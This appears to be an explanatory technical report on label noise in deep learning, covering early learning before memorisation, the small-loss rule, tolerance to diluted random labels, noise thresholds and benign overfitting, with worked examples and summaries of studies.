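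Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, give the most detailed timetable. They trained multilayer perceptrons with two hidden layers of 512 units on the 60,000 MNIST training digits, using batches of 256 and Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. Each wrong label was drawn uniformly at random from the incorrect classes. The table gives averages over ten runs at each noise level.

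| Wrong labels | Mislabelled digits still given their true class at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best test accuracy | Epoch when the network reproduces 10% of wrong labels | Epoch when it reproduces 50% | Test accuracy at epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 43.0% |
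| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 20.0% |

The networks reproduced at most 3% of the wrong labels at epoch 5, and 96% to 98% by epoch 200. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, well before the networks had memorised many wrong labels. An engineer could not have used training accuracy to decide when to stop. With 80% of labels wrong, accuracy on the training labels was only 20% at epoch 5, although the networks still gave most digits their true class.

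The networks didn't always switch directly from the true class to the wrong label. When 80% of labels were wrong, at around epoch 16 they assigned 36% of the mislabelled digits to a third class. They seem to stop predicting the true class before they learn the wrong label.

Stopping at the best epoch would therefore have given test accuracy between 12 and 66 points higher than training to the end. Two methods came close to this without labels known to be correct. Holding out 1,000 digits with equally noisy labels, and stopping when accuracy on them peaked, gave test accuracy between 0.3 and 2 points below the best epoch. Label Wave, which stops when the number of training pictures whose predicted class changes from one epoch to the next first reaches a minimum, ended between 0.1 and 1.1 points below. Baygorrea and Gomes saw similar results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures,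 and with other optimisers. But all their networks had the same simple design, and all their noise was artificial.

### Why shared patterns come first

A linear model shows the mechanism without the complications of a deep network. Its output for each example is a weighted sum of the example's features, and its loss is half the sum of squared errors. Here *y* is the list of the *n* training labels, *f* is the list of current outputs and *e* = *y* − *f* is the list of errors. Each entry *Kᵢⱼ* of the table *K* measures how similar examples *i* and *j* are, and is calculated by multiplying their corresponding features and adding the products.

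One step of gradient descent with step size η changes the output for example *i* by

η (*Kᵢ*₁*e*₁ + *Kᵢ*₂*e*₂ + … + *Kᵢₙeₙ*).

So each training example pulls the outputs of similar examples towards its own label. For the whole list of errors, a step gives

new *e* = (*I* − η*K*) *e*,

where *I* is the identity matrix.

Because *K* is symmetric, it has *n* perpendicular eigenvectors, and multiplying one by *K* only rescales it by its eigenvalue λ. Each training step therefore multiplies the error along eigenvector *i* by (1 − ηλᵢ), leaving a fraction (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ after *t* steps. Each eigenvector is a pattern of values over the training set. The pattern "+1 on every truck, −1 on every deer" has a large λ because many similar examples have the same value and their contributions add up. The pattern "+1 on this truck, −1 on a nearly identical image, 0 elsewhere" has a tiny λ because the two contributions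 almost cancel.

Suppose η = 0.5 and training runs for 20 steps. Along a direction with λ = 1, the error falls to 0.5²⁰ of its initial value, or about a millionth. Along a direction with λ = 0.01, it falls only to 0.995²⁰, or about 90%, and halving it takes about 138 steps.

Suppose we have 10,000 examples with true labels of +1 or −1, and the true pattern lies entirely within ten directions with λ = 1, while the other 9,990 directions have λ = 0.01. Each label is then flipped with probability 20%. On average, a label is now 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times its true value, so the labels are the true pattern scaled down to 0.6, plus a remainder. For an example whose true label is +1, the remainder is −1.6 if the label was flipped and +0.4 if it wasn't. Because the flips are random, the remainder spreads evenly over all 10,000 directions, and the ten fast directions hold only about a thousandth of it.

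After 20 steps the model has fitted nearly all of the scaled-down pattern and about 9.5% of the remainder. A flipped example whose true label is +1 gets an output of about 0.6 − 1.6 × 0.095 = 0.45. This is positive, so the model still predicts the true label rather than the flipped one it was trained on. The output turns negative only after about 94 steps, when the model has fitted 37.5% of the remainder. Stopping training between steps 20 and 94 would give a model that has learned the pattern and predicts the true label for every flipped example.

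This account assumes that the label flips are unrelated to the directions the model learns quickly. If someone flipped the labels of a whole group of similar pictures, the change would lie along one of those directions, and the model would learn it about as quickly as the true pattern.

The equations for linear models approximately apply to very wide deep networks, because *K* stays nearly constant during training, but in ordinary deep networks *K* changes as the network learns its features. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (Bathula and Joshi, 2026) provides some evidence that the linear account carries over to deep networks. Bathula and Joshi computed the gradient for the network's last layer on each training image, then measured how many directions these gradients spread over, using a quantity called effective rank. If the gradients spread equally over ten directions, the effective rank is 10.

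The effective rank rose while networks memorised wrong labels and fell again afterwards, in two convolutional designs and a vision transformer. In a series of runs, its peak rose from about 29 with clean labels to about 97 with 60% of labels corrupted. Bathula and Joshi also ranked pictures by how much the effective rank fell without them. Among the 100 highest-ranked pictures, between 69% and 96% had wrong labels under artificial noise, and 94% did on the human-labelled version of CIFAR-10. So wrong labels push the network in directions that the correct ones barely use, as the linear model predicts. But the effective rank measures the spread of last-layer gradients, not how fast the network learns along each direction, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

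### What theorists have proved

Li and colleagues proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer. Their training set consists of clusters of similar inputs that share a true label. Labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and the labels of any two classes differ by at least δ. In each cluster, at most a share ρ of the labels is wrong. If ρ is at most δ/8, the clusters are tight and distinct enough, and the network is wide enough, then after a limited number of steps the network gives the true class for every training input and for any new input close to a cluster centre. During this phase the parameters stay near their random starting values, and they have to move much further to fit the wrong labels. The required width depends on the number of clusters and how distinct they are, not on the number of examples.

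The proof relies on the Jacobian, the table of how each output responds to each parameter, having roughly as many important directions as there are clusters. These directions act like the fast directions in the linear model. Li and colleagues found similar structure in the Jacobian of networks trained on CIFAR-10.

The theorem holds for any choice of flipped labels, whether random or picked by an attacker, as long as no cluster exceeds its limit. With two classes labelled −1 and 1, δ is 2 and the limit is 25% per cluster. With ten classes spaced evenly along the same interval, δ is 2/9 and the limit falls to about 2.8%. Placing ten classes on one line makes them artificially hard to tell apart, so the second figure probably reflects the proof more than real classifiers. Because the limit applies to each cluster separately, an attacker can get round it by concentrating flips in a few clusters.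 If 50,000 examples form 100 equal clusters, 1,000 flips are enough to relabel two whole clusters.

Sheng Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, based a training method on the idea that networks learn in two phases. According to *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021), which applies the method, their theorem describes how training moves first towards the true solution and then towards a false one.

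The formula for the gradient helps explain why the network learns the true pattern first and the wrong labels later. With cross-entropy loss, each picture's gradient on the score of its labelled class has size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives that class. Early in training, the correct labels have more effect because they agree with one another. Once the network has learned them, their gradients are small and the wrong labels have more effect. Suppose 80 of every 100 pictures have correct labels, and the network gives those labels a probability of 0.95 and the 20 wrong labels a probability of 0.01. The gradient sizes then add up to 80 × 0.05 = 4 for the correctly labelled pictures and 20 × 0.99 = 19.8 for the wrongly labelled ones.

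Early-learning regularisation counters this by adding a penalty to the loss. The method keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each picture and penalises the network when its current prediction moves away from that average. If the average dates from the early phase, it mostly favours the true class, so the penalty keeps the network predicting that class. When Sheng Liu and colleagues kept the running averages but left out the penalty, the averages eventually drifted to the wrong labels and accuracy dropped.

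Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, show that fitting wrong labels does not always make a network less accurate on new data. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, of which 1,400 were automobiles randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". In smaller and shallower networks, accuracy on new cats and dogs eventually fell as the networks memorised the automobiles. In the larger, deeper convolutional networks, this accuracy was highest after the network had fitted every automobile, and early stopping brought no visible gain. They saw the same behaviour when they put the random labels on cats and dogs instead.

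Boncoraglio and Zdeborová then solved a kernel model exactly, which is a linear model with a more flexible measure of similarity. They used continuous time, where the factor (1 − ηλ)ᵗ becomes e^(−λ*t*). For large datasets with many features, the kernel matrix *K* splits into two parts. One part reflects how similar the inputs are and lets the model learn the shared rule. The other adds the same constant to every direction, which lets the model fit individual labels. Whether early stopping helps depends only on the ratio of the two. At some ratios test error rises again late in training, while at others it keeps falling until the model has fitted every label. At the boundary between these two cases, fitting every label gives the lowest test error of any kernel in the family at any stopping time. So a model can learn the pattern first and then fit the random labels without raising its test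 error. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová do not claim to explain how large convolutional networks reach such a favourable state.

### A case where wrong labels come first

Liu and Lu (2026) report the opposite order in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*. They trained two-layer networks to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and return the remainder after division by 113. They used half of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and gave a share of these a random wrong answer. Early in training, accuracy on the wrong labels rose before accuracy on the right ones. The difference in speed was moderate, but it appeared with several optimisers and was larger when fewer labels were wrong.

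Liu and Lu trained with full batches, so every step used the whole training set. For small steps, the loss of a group of examples falls by η times the overlap between the group's gradient and the gradient of the whole set. Dividing this by the group's size gives the average progress per example. At the start of training, the gradients of the right and wrong groups partly conflicted, but both losses fell, and the smaller, wrong group made more progress per example. With full batches, the same push towards the same wrong labels recurs at every step. With small batches, each batch holds different wrong labels, and a push that helps to memorise one batch generally doesn't help with the next. Liu and Lu therefore expect the wrong group's advantage to weaken or disappear under ordinary small-batch training.

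The task itself may add to the effect. Pictures of trucks resemble each other and share a label, but pairs of numbers in the same row share their first number and all have different sums. In the linear model, the correct answers have almost no component along the directions it learns fastest, and all the other pairs in a row count as evidence against each correct sum. A wrong answer can coincide with the correct sum of another pair in its row, and then the two reinforce each other. This would also explain why the difference was larger when fewer labels were wrong, because a wrong answer then has more correct sums to coincide with. On this task the networks fit all the training labels quickly and generalise only much later, a delay known as grokking, so they don't have a normal early-learning phase.

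To show that the effect isn't limited to arithmetic, Liu and Lu repeated the test on MNIST, again with full batches.

| Wrong labels | Epoch | Accuracy on wrong labels | Accuracy on right labels | Chance match with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 10.87% | 2.86% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 2 | 6.47% | 46.29% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 1 | 10.75% | 2.89% | 10.8% |
| 20% | 2 | 5.71% | 48.09% | 5.8% |

The last column, which this report adds to the paper's figures, is the rate at which a network would reproduce the wrong labels if it had memorised none of them. A network that gives 2.86% of the digits their true class gives the other 97.14% a wrong class, which matches a random wrong label one time in nine, so the expected rate is 10.8%. The measured figures are very close to the last column in all four rows, so the MNIST result is poor evidence of early memorisation. After one update the network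 was worse than chance at predicting the true classes, and that alone raises its agreement with random wrong labels. This explanation doesn't work for the arithmetic task, where a chance match occurs less than 1% of the time, so the reversed order there seems genuine.

The gap between the two 2026 studies is partly a difference in units. Baygorrea and Gomes trained on 60,000 digits in batches of 256, which gives 235 updates per epoch, so their measurement at epoch 5 came after almost 1,200 updates. With full batches, epoch 5 comes after five updates. Liu and Lu's MNIST networks had reversed the order by their second update, and Baygorrea and Gomes's results do not rule out a reversal that short. For image classifiers trained in the usual way, early learning remains the better-supported account.

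### The small-loss rule

The most direct use of early learning is the small-loss rule, which treats the training examples with the highest losses after a few epochs as mislabelled. Early in training, a classifier might give an image of a truck a probability of 0.95 for "truck" and 0.005 for "deer". The loss is then 0.05 if the label is "truck" and 5.3 if it is "deer". Bathula and Joshi give Co-teaching as an example of a method built on this rule. It trains two networks side by side, and each picks the small-loss examples for the other.

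Baygorrea and Gomes measured how well the loss separates right labels from wrong ones, using the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled digit has a higher loss than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 0.5. The loss averaged over the first 10 epochs scored between 0.977 and 0.999, depending on the noise level. Over the first 50 epochs, it still scored 0.998 with 20% of labels wrong, but only 0.722 with 80% wrong, because by then the networks had memorised many of the wrong labels. Scores based only on the network's uncertainty, without the label, did much worse, at 0.69 or less over the first 10 epochs, because they don't measure the disagreement between label and prediction that identifies wrong labels.

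The rule needs the right stopping time and a suitable cut-off. An engineer who expects 20% of 50,000 labels to be wrong might discard the 10,000 pictures with the highest losses. If an attacker has flipped only 1,000 labels, at least 9,000 of the discarded pictures are correctly labelled. Many of these will be the hard examples that Arpit and colleagues found, such as a truck cropped at the cab, because unusual pictures have high losses early in training even when their labels are correct. These examples are the ones the classifier most needs for unusual cases.

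Using high loss to pick out wrong labels assumes that they don't form a pattern of their own. Suppose a network has so far learned only how often each label occurs on trucks. If uniform noise makes 36% of truck labels wrong, then 64% of trucks are labelled "truck" and 4% have each of the other labels. A right label has a loss of 0.45 and a wrong one 3.2, so they are easy to tell apart. Now suppose instead that 40% of trucks are labelled "automobile" and the rest correctly. A right label has a loss of 0.51 and a wrong one 0.92. The share of wrong labels has barely changed, but most of the gap in loss has gone, and the label on a truck that looks a bit like a car could easily be misjudged.

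Baygorrea and Gomes saw networks learn a pattern in wrong labels before memorising them. When they relabelled 40% of each digit class as the next digit, the networks reproduced 21% of the wrong labels after one epoch, compared with about 1% under uniform noise at the same rate. The networks had begun to give the next digit for part of each class, regardless of which examples had been relabelled. In another experiment, Baygorrea and Gomes gave every training digit a random *wrong* label. The networks learned to avoid the right answer, and test accuracy ended at 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing.

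A network therefore learns the true classes first only when they are the strongest pattern in the labels. Random flips have no pattern, so the network fits them later. An attacker can choose flips that do have one, and an attack called BadLabel chooses flips that the network fits before the correct labels.

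## How can training succeed when wrong labels far outnumber right ones?

The true classes can be the strongest pattern in a training set even when nearly nine labels in ten are wrong. Random errors spread over all the classes, so "truck" can still be the most common label (the plurality label) on pictures of trucks, even if most of them carry some other label. In 2017 a group at MIT and Cornell tested how small this label's lead can get before a network stops learning it.

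### Adding wrong labels without removing right ones

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept a fixed set of correctly labelled pictures and added α randomly labelled examples for each one. They trained ordinary networks on the mixture, without trying to find or correct bad labels, and tested them on correctly labelled pictures.

| Dataset | α | Chance that a label is right | Chance of each wrong class | Network | Test accuracy |
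|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 4-layer convolutional network | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 101-layer ResNet | over 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 18-layer ResNet | over 70% (top-5) |

A ResNet, or residual network, is a deep convolutional network in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. Smaller networks performed worse. On MNIST at α = 100, a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached only about 40% accuracy.

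Rolnick and colleagues added label noise by repeating the same pictures rather than adding new ones. Each picture appeared once with its correct label and α times with a random label. At α = 100, each digit therefore appears 101 times, with on average 11 copies labelled correctly and 10 copies for each wrong class. The full MNIST training set of 60,000 digits would grow to about six million examples, but it would still contain the 60,000 guaranteed correct labels.

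This design might make the task artificially easy, because no network can fit a picture labelled "3", "7" and "1" in turn. To check, the researchers took 2,500 correctly labelled MNIST digits and drew the randomly labelled examples either from those same digits or, without repeats, from the rest of the dataset. The results were essentially the same. But the rest of MNIST has only 23 digits for each of the 2,500, so this check could not cover α = 100.

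### The loss that random labels leave behind

A label in the diluted set is a guaranteed one with probability 1/(1 + α) and a random draw with probability α/(1 + α). With *K* classes, a picture of true class *t* therefore gets its labels with these probabilities:

*qₜ* = 1/(1 + α) + α/(*K*(1 + α)) for the true class,
*qₖ* = α/(*K*(1 + α)) for each wrong class.

With ten classes and α = 100 uniformly random labels for each clean label, the true class gets an expected 11/101 of the labels and each other class gets 10/101. The true class leads by 1/(1 + α) for any number of classes, so no finite amount of uniform noise removes the lead.

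Rolnick and colleagues asked what training would do if each step used an infinitely large batch. The loss on each picture would then be its average over all the labels that the picture could have received:

*H* = −(1/(1 + α)) log *pₜ* − (α/(*K*(1 + α))) (log *p*₁ + … + log *p_K*),

where *pₖ* is the probability that the network gives class *k*. The first term is the ordinary loss on the correct label, divided by 1 + α. The second term treats all classes alike and is smallest when the network gives them equal probabilities.

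To minimise the sum, we collect the terms for each class, which gives *H* = −(*q*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *q_K* log *p_K*). A small increase in *pₖ* lowers *H* at the rate *qₖ*/*pₖ*. The probabilities must add up to one, so the network can raise one only by lowering another. At the minimum no such exchange helps, so *qₖ*/*pₖ* is the same for every class. The *p*s and the *q*s each add up to one, so this ratio is 1 and *pₖ* = *qₖ*. This is the only minimum because −log is convex.

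At α = 100, the best possible network therefore gives the true class a probability of 10.9% and each other class 9.9%. It is barely more confident than a random guess, but it still classifies correctly because a classifier returns its most probable class.

An engineer would see almost no sign of this success during training. A network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.3026, only slightly above the minimum of *H*, 2.3022. Accuracy on the noisy labels can rise only from 10% to 10.9% as the network learns to recognise every digit.

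When the network still gives all classes equal probabilities, the gradient of *H* with respect to its scores has the same direction as the gradient without noise and is exactly 1/(1 + α) times as large. To simulate infinite batches, Rolnick and colleagues trained a two-layer convolutional network on clean MNIST digits with *H* as the loss. Its accuracy did not fall as α rose. So on average, random labels shrink the gradient towards the right answer without changing its direction. The damage in real training comes from averaging over too few labels.

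### How many labels are enough

We can roughly estimate how many labels the network has to average over, using a calculation that is not in the 2017 paper. Suppose the network treats a neighbourhood of similar pictures alike, so that their labels act as votes on one shared answer. Assume also that these pictures all have the same true class and that their labels are drawn independently with the probabilities above.

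At α = 100 with ten classes, we can compare the true class with one particular wrong class. Each label adds 1 to the true class's lead with probability 11/101, subtracts 1 with probability 10/101 and otherwise changes nothing. After *n* labels the expected lead is *n*/101, and its standard deviation is about 0.456√*n*. The lead grows in proportion to *n* but the chance variation grows only with √*n*, so enough votes always settle the matter. The lead equals three standard deviations when

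*n*/101 = 3 × 0.456√*n*,

which gives √*n* ≈ 138 and *n* ≈ 19,000. The true class then has about 2,070 votes and each wrong class about 1,880, with a standard deviation of about 63 on the difference. A given wrong class would come out ahead about once in 740 tries.

Only about 190 of those 19,000 labels are guaranteed ones. For other values of α, the same calculation gives the number of guaranteed labels that a neighbourhood needs:

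9 × (2α/*K* + α/(1 + α)).

With ten classes, the requirement is about 26 at α = 10, 99 at α = 50 and 189 at α = 100. The second term soon levels off near 1, so the requirement grows linearly with α. The total number of examples grows roughly with the square of α, because there are α random labels for each guaranteed one.

Rolnick and colleagues measured how many correct labels training needs by varying the number of correctly labelled MNIST digits. To reach 90% accuracy, their network needed about 2,000 at α = 10 and about 10,000 at α = 50, or 22,000 and 510,000 examples in total. Accuracy was poor below the critical amount, and extra data helped little above it. A ResNet on ImageNet behaved similarly. They found that the amount of clean data needed grew slightly faster than linearly with α. The vote count predicts that 3.8 times as many guaranteed labels are needed at α = 50 as at α = 10,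 but the MNIST network needed 5 times as many. The count therefore matches the trend roughly but somewhat underestimates the increase. This may be because networks learn by noisy steps instead of tallying votes, and probably use the signal less efficiently when it is weak.

The count also shows that a network can't work out a picture's class from that picture's labels alone. With 101 labels on each digit, the true class is the most common one only about 16% of the time. Memorising each digit's mix of labels would still lower the training loss by about 0.045, roughly a hundred times as much as learning to recognise the digits. The networks reached 91% accuracy on new digits, which suggests that they learned the shared pattern first, as early learning predicts, and then did little of this memorising.

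### Batch size and learning rate

Rolnick and colleagues used batches of 128 in most experiments. With 100 random labels for every label guaranteed to be correct (α = 100), such a batch holds on average 1.3 guaranteed labels. The gradients from the random labels largely but not completely cancel. When they varied the batch size from 32 to 256 on MNIST, larger batches made the network more robust to noise. They describe label noise as reducing the effective batch size.

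As with the vote count, the useful part of a batch's average gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/(1 + α), while the random part shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(batch size). Once α is large, doubling it therefore requires a batch about four times as large to keep the two parts in the same ratio.

Lowering the learning rate (the step size) has a similar effect, because the network's parameters then reflect an average over many batches. On CIFAR-10, the best learning rate fell as label noise rose. A rate of 1 was best on clean data but made training unstable on noisy data.

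The main results depend on this kind of tuning. Rolnick and colleagues tried four learning rates at each noise level and kept the best. An engineer with only noisy labels would struggle to do the same at α = 100, where a perfect classifier and a useless one differ by less than one percentage point in their agreement with the labels. Rolnick and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation still requires expert-checked test sets.

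### Noise that favours some classes

To imitate class-conditional noise, Rolnick and colleagues added a parameter δ that sets how common the leading wrong class is. At δ = 0 the noise is uniform, and at δ = 1 the leading wrong class is as common as the correct one. The other wrong classes get linearly decreasing shares. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST at α = 20, ordering the wrong classes from most to least easily confused with the true digit, from least to most, or at random.

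In all three cases, accuracy stayed close to its value under uniform noise until δ came near 1. A bias towards random classes did slightly more harm than a bias towards easily confused ones. The paper suggests that this may help explain why networks often do well on real noisy datasets.

We would expect this plateau from the vote count. The lead over the strongest wrong class shrinks to roughly 1 − δ of its original size, so the number of votes needed grows as 1/(1 − δ)², to about four times as many at δ = 0.5 and a hundred times as many at δ = 0.9. Under uniform noise at α = 20, a neighbourhood needs only about 45 guaranteed labels. MNIST has about 6,000 digits per class, so that number has a lot of room to grow. At δ = 1 no number of votes is enough.

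They also tried random labels on pictures from elsewhere. A six-layer network lost about half as much accuracy when the randomly labelled pictures came from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, as when they came from CIFAR-10 itself. When the added images were white noise, accuracy did not drop, however many were added. This fits the idea of voting by neighbourhood, since white noise looks like no photograph and its labels have little influence on how the network classifies photographs. Random labels do the most harm on pictures like those the classifier will later see, which are the ones a dishonest labelling firm would be relabelling.

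### When wrong labels replace right ones

The dilution results seem to contradict the partly corrupted runs of Zhang and colleagues, in which test error rose steadily towards the level of random guessing. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) allows a closer comparison. Li and colleagues replaced 80% or 90% of the CIFAR-10 labels with random draws from all ten classes, which gives the same label frequencies as α = 4 and α = 9. They then trained an 18-layer ResNet for 300 epochs.

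| CIFAR-10 experiment | Guaranteed labels | Random labels | Chance that a label is right | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolnick and colleagues, α = 10 | 50,000 | 500,000 | 18% | over 85% |
| Li and colleagues, 80% replaced | 10,000 | 40,000 | 28% | 62.9% best, 26.1% at the end |
| Li and colleagues, 90% replaced | 5,000 | 45,000 | 19% | 42.7% best, 16.8% at the end |

The first and last rows have almost the same label quality but very different accuracy. Some of the gap may come from the networks, since one has 101 layers and the other 18, but the data differ more. Replacement leaves a tenth of the guaranteed labels, and it gives each picture a single label, so the network can fit all 50,000 labels and eventually comes close. At the 80% rate, this memorisation lowers accuracy from 62.9% to 26.1% during training.

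Even when most labels are wrong, the full set should still hold most of the information. By the vote count, a neighbourhood needs about 70 labels in total at the 80% rate and about 240 at the 90% rate, and each true class has 5,000 pictures. Results from the DivideMix method support this. Like Co-teaching, it trains two networks that use the small-loss rule to pick out wrong labels for each other, but it still learns from the pictures whose labels it discards. On the same corrupted labels, it reached 93.2% accuracy at the 80% rate and 76.0% at the 90% rate.

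Rolnick and colleagues concluded that losing correct labels does more damage than gaining wrong ones. The table's results for ordinary training are consistent with that. But DivideMix lost only about three points between the 20% and 80% rates, so the way ordinary training handles the labels causes much of the damage at 80%. DivideMix lost another 17 points at 90%, where the shortage of correct labels itself probably starts to matter.

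### Repeats on newer networks

More recently, *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) tested a milder form of dilution. Adding incorrectly labelled data to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 moderately reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from its clean values of 95.3% and 79.0%. The paper also reports training ViT-Base, a vision transformer, from scratch on all 1.28 million ImageNet pictures. With 50% incorrect labels, its accuracy improved slightly.

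The researchers attribute the improvement to the extra training compute that came with the larger dataset, so the noisy and clean runs are not directly comparable. Having 50% wrong labels also means α is about 1, which is far easier than the α = 5 used in 2017. With 1,000 classes, each wrong class is very rare. The paper does support the batch-size finding, because the researchers had to use larger batches to keep training stable on smaller subsets of ImageNet with heavy noise.

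### The (*K* − 1)/*K* threshold

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem based on the plurality argument. "Symmetric" noise is another name for uniform noise, and the rate *r* here is the share of labels that are wrong. The theorem covers a classifier that estimates how often each *noisy* label occurs for a given input and returns the most frequent one. If *r* is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, which is 90% for ten classes, the classifier's error, measured against correct labels, approaches the lowest achievable error as the training set grows without limit. This result does not require knowing *r* or correcting for it.

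The proof is short. If *pₖ* is the probability that an input truly belongs to class *k*, then the probability that its noisy label is *k* is

*qₖ* = *r*/(*K* − 1) + (1 − *rK*/(*K* − 1)) *pₖ*.

The number multiplying *pₖ* is positive exactly when *r* is below (*K* − 1)/*K*. A larger *pₖ* then means a larger *qₖ*, so the noise keeps the classes in the same order. Suppose a blurred picture is a truck with probability 0.6 and an automobile with probability 0.4. With half of all labels wrong and ten classes, the noisy probabilities are 0.32 and 0.23, so "truck" is still the more probable label. Dilution always keeps the share of wrong labels below the threshold, which is 90% for ten classes. Even at α = 100, the share is 90/101, or 89.1%.

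The theorem depends on three assumptions:

- The noise is the same for every input, and all wrong classes are equally likely.
- The training set is infinitely large. The theorem doesn't give a rate, so it cannot tell an engineer whether 50,000 examples are enough.
- The estimates of the noisy label frequencies are "*L*₁-consistent", meaning that their average absolute error shrinks to zero as the data grow.

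Priebe and colleagues rely on earlier proofs for the last assumption, which cover certain networks with fewer parameters than examples, and certain larger networks whose starting values, step size and number of steps are set in a prescribed way. A network that has fitted every label in a dataset like CIFAR-10 does not satisfy the assumption in any useful sense, because it gives each training picture's label a probability near 1 instead of a probability that matches how often similar pictures get that label.

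In their simulations, convolutional networks lost accuracy very slowly on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until the noise reached 90%, even without being forced to meet the condition. The 18-layer ResNet in the DivideMix paper did much worse, so ordinary training does not reliably get close to the threshold.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) derive the missing rate in *Label Noise*. They define relative signal strength, κ, as the lead of the best class in the noisy probabilities divided by its lead in the true ones, using the rival class that gives the smallest ratio. For uniform noise, κ is 1/(1 + α). They show that a method that ignores the noise and minimises errors on the training labels has excess error of at most about (1/κ)√(*V*/*n*), where *V* measures how rich the collection of available classifiers is. This assumes the collection contains the best classifier for the noisy labels. They also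 prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

To keep that bound constant, *n* must grow as (1 + α)². Only one example in 1 + α is guaranteed to have a correct label, so the number of guaranteed correct labels must grow in proportion to 1 + α. A general theorem therefore gives the same linear growth as the vote count.

Their experiments included a two-stage system like those of Bansal and colleagues, with a linear classifier too simple to memorise the labels. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changed as uniform noise increased, while a ResNet-50 trained end to end on the noisy labels got steadily worse.

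Zhu and colleagues prove that only uniform noise is harmless for every possible dataset. To guarantee that the most probable class stays the same, the wrong labels on each input must be spread evenly over the wrong classes, and the true class must stay more likely than any of them. Even spreading matters because some inputs may be nearly ambiguous. If a picture is a truck with probability 0.51 and an automobile with probability 0.49, a slight bias towards "automobile" is enough to make that the more probable label. If no inputs are ambiguous, the true class only has to be the most common label on each of them.

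The threshold can therefore be much lower for class-conditional noise. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) consider errors split equally among *s* wrong classes. If a share *r* of a class's labels is wrong, the true class keeps 1 − *r* and each of the *s* classes gets *r*/*s*, so the shares are equal when *r* = *s*/(*s* + 1). The threshold is 90% when errors go to all nine wrong classes of a ten-class dataset, but 50% when they go to only one, even if the dataset has 1,000 classes. Their small networks, trained on artificial data, lost accuracy sharply near these thresholds. Priebe and colleagues also found a limit of about 50% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when they moved labels only to the next class.

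The 90% threshold is far higher than the 2.8% per cluster that Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak proved for early stopping, and Priebe and colleagues call the older bound much looser. But unlike the older bound, the 90% threshold holds only for random flips.

Rolnick and colleagues state the same restriction. They model unreliable labels "by an unknown stochastic process rather than by the output of an adversary", and repeat at the end that "our studies focus on non-adversarial noise". They think this is natural for data gathered from the environment, where nobody is trying to mislead the classifier. The result depends on this restriction, because wrong labels cancel out only when they fall on pictures independently and no wrong class gathers too many. An attacker who gives a group of similar pictures the same wrong label breaks both conditions.

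## What harm can memorised wrong labels do when test accuracy stays high?

Memorising wrong labels often makes a network less accurate on new pictures, but not always. In benign overfitting, a model fits every noisy training label and still predicts new examples almost as well as the best possible model. The model still stores the wrong labels, though, and an attacker may be able to exploit them by making small changes to its inputs.

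### How a model can fit an error and still predict well

The nearest neighbour rule is a simple model that fits every label. It gives a new point the label of the closest training point. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, about 5% of new points get a wrong class, because each wrong label applies to all the space closer to its training point than to any other.

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, showed that a model can fit a wrong label while letting it affect predictions in a much smaller region than the nearest neighbour rule would. One of their methods joins the training points into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions, and blends the corner labels inside each shape. Suppose all three corners of a triangle should be labelled 0, but one is mislabelled 1. The blended value exceeds one half only in a smaller triangle at the wrong corner,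 with half the side length and therefore a quarter of the area. In *d* dimensions, the wrong label changes the prediction in 1/2ᵈ of the shape, compared with about 1/*d* under the nearest neighbour rule. In ten dimensions, that is about 0.1% instead of about 10%.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens in linear regression with more features than examples. They studied the shortest weights that fit the data exactly, which are the ones that gradient descent from zero reaches. Fitting the noise then adds an error of roughly

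σ² (*k*/*n* + *n*/*R*),

ignoring constant factors. Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, *n* is the number of examples, *k* is the number of directions in which the data vary a lot, and *R* is the effective number of remaining directions, in which they vary little.

With 1,000 examples, 10 strong features of variance 1, 100,000 weak features of variance 0.0001 and noise of variance 1, the formula gives 10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000 = 0.02, so fitting all 1,000 noisy labels exactly barely raises the test error. This is possible because each example's weak features are nearly unrelated to any other example's. Squaring an example's weak features and adding them up gives about 10, while multiplying them by another example's weak features and adding up gives only about 0.03 in size. To raise its output on one example by 1, the model adds a tenth of that example's weak features to its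 weights, which changes its output on any other example by only about 0.003 in size. A thousand such changes have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.1, or 0.01 when squared, which is the *n*/*R* term.

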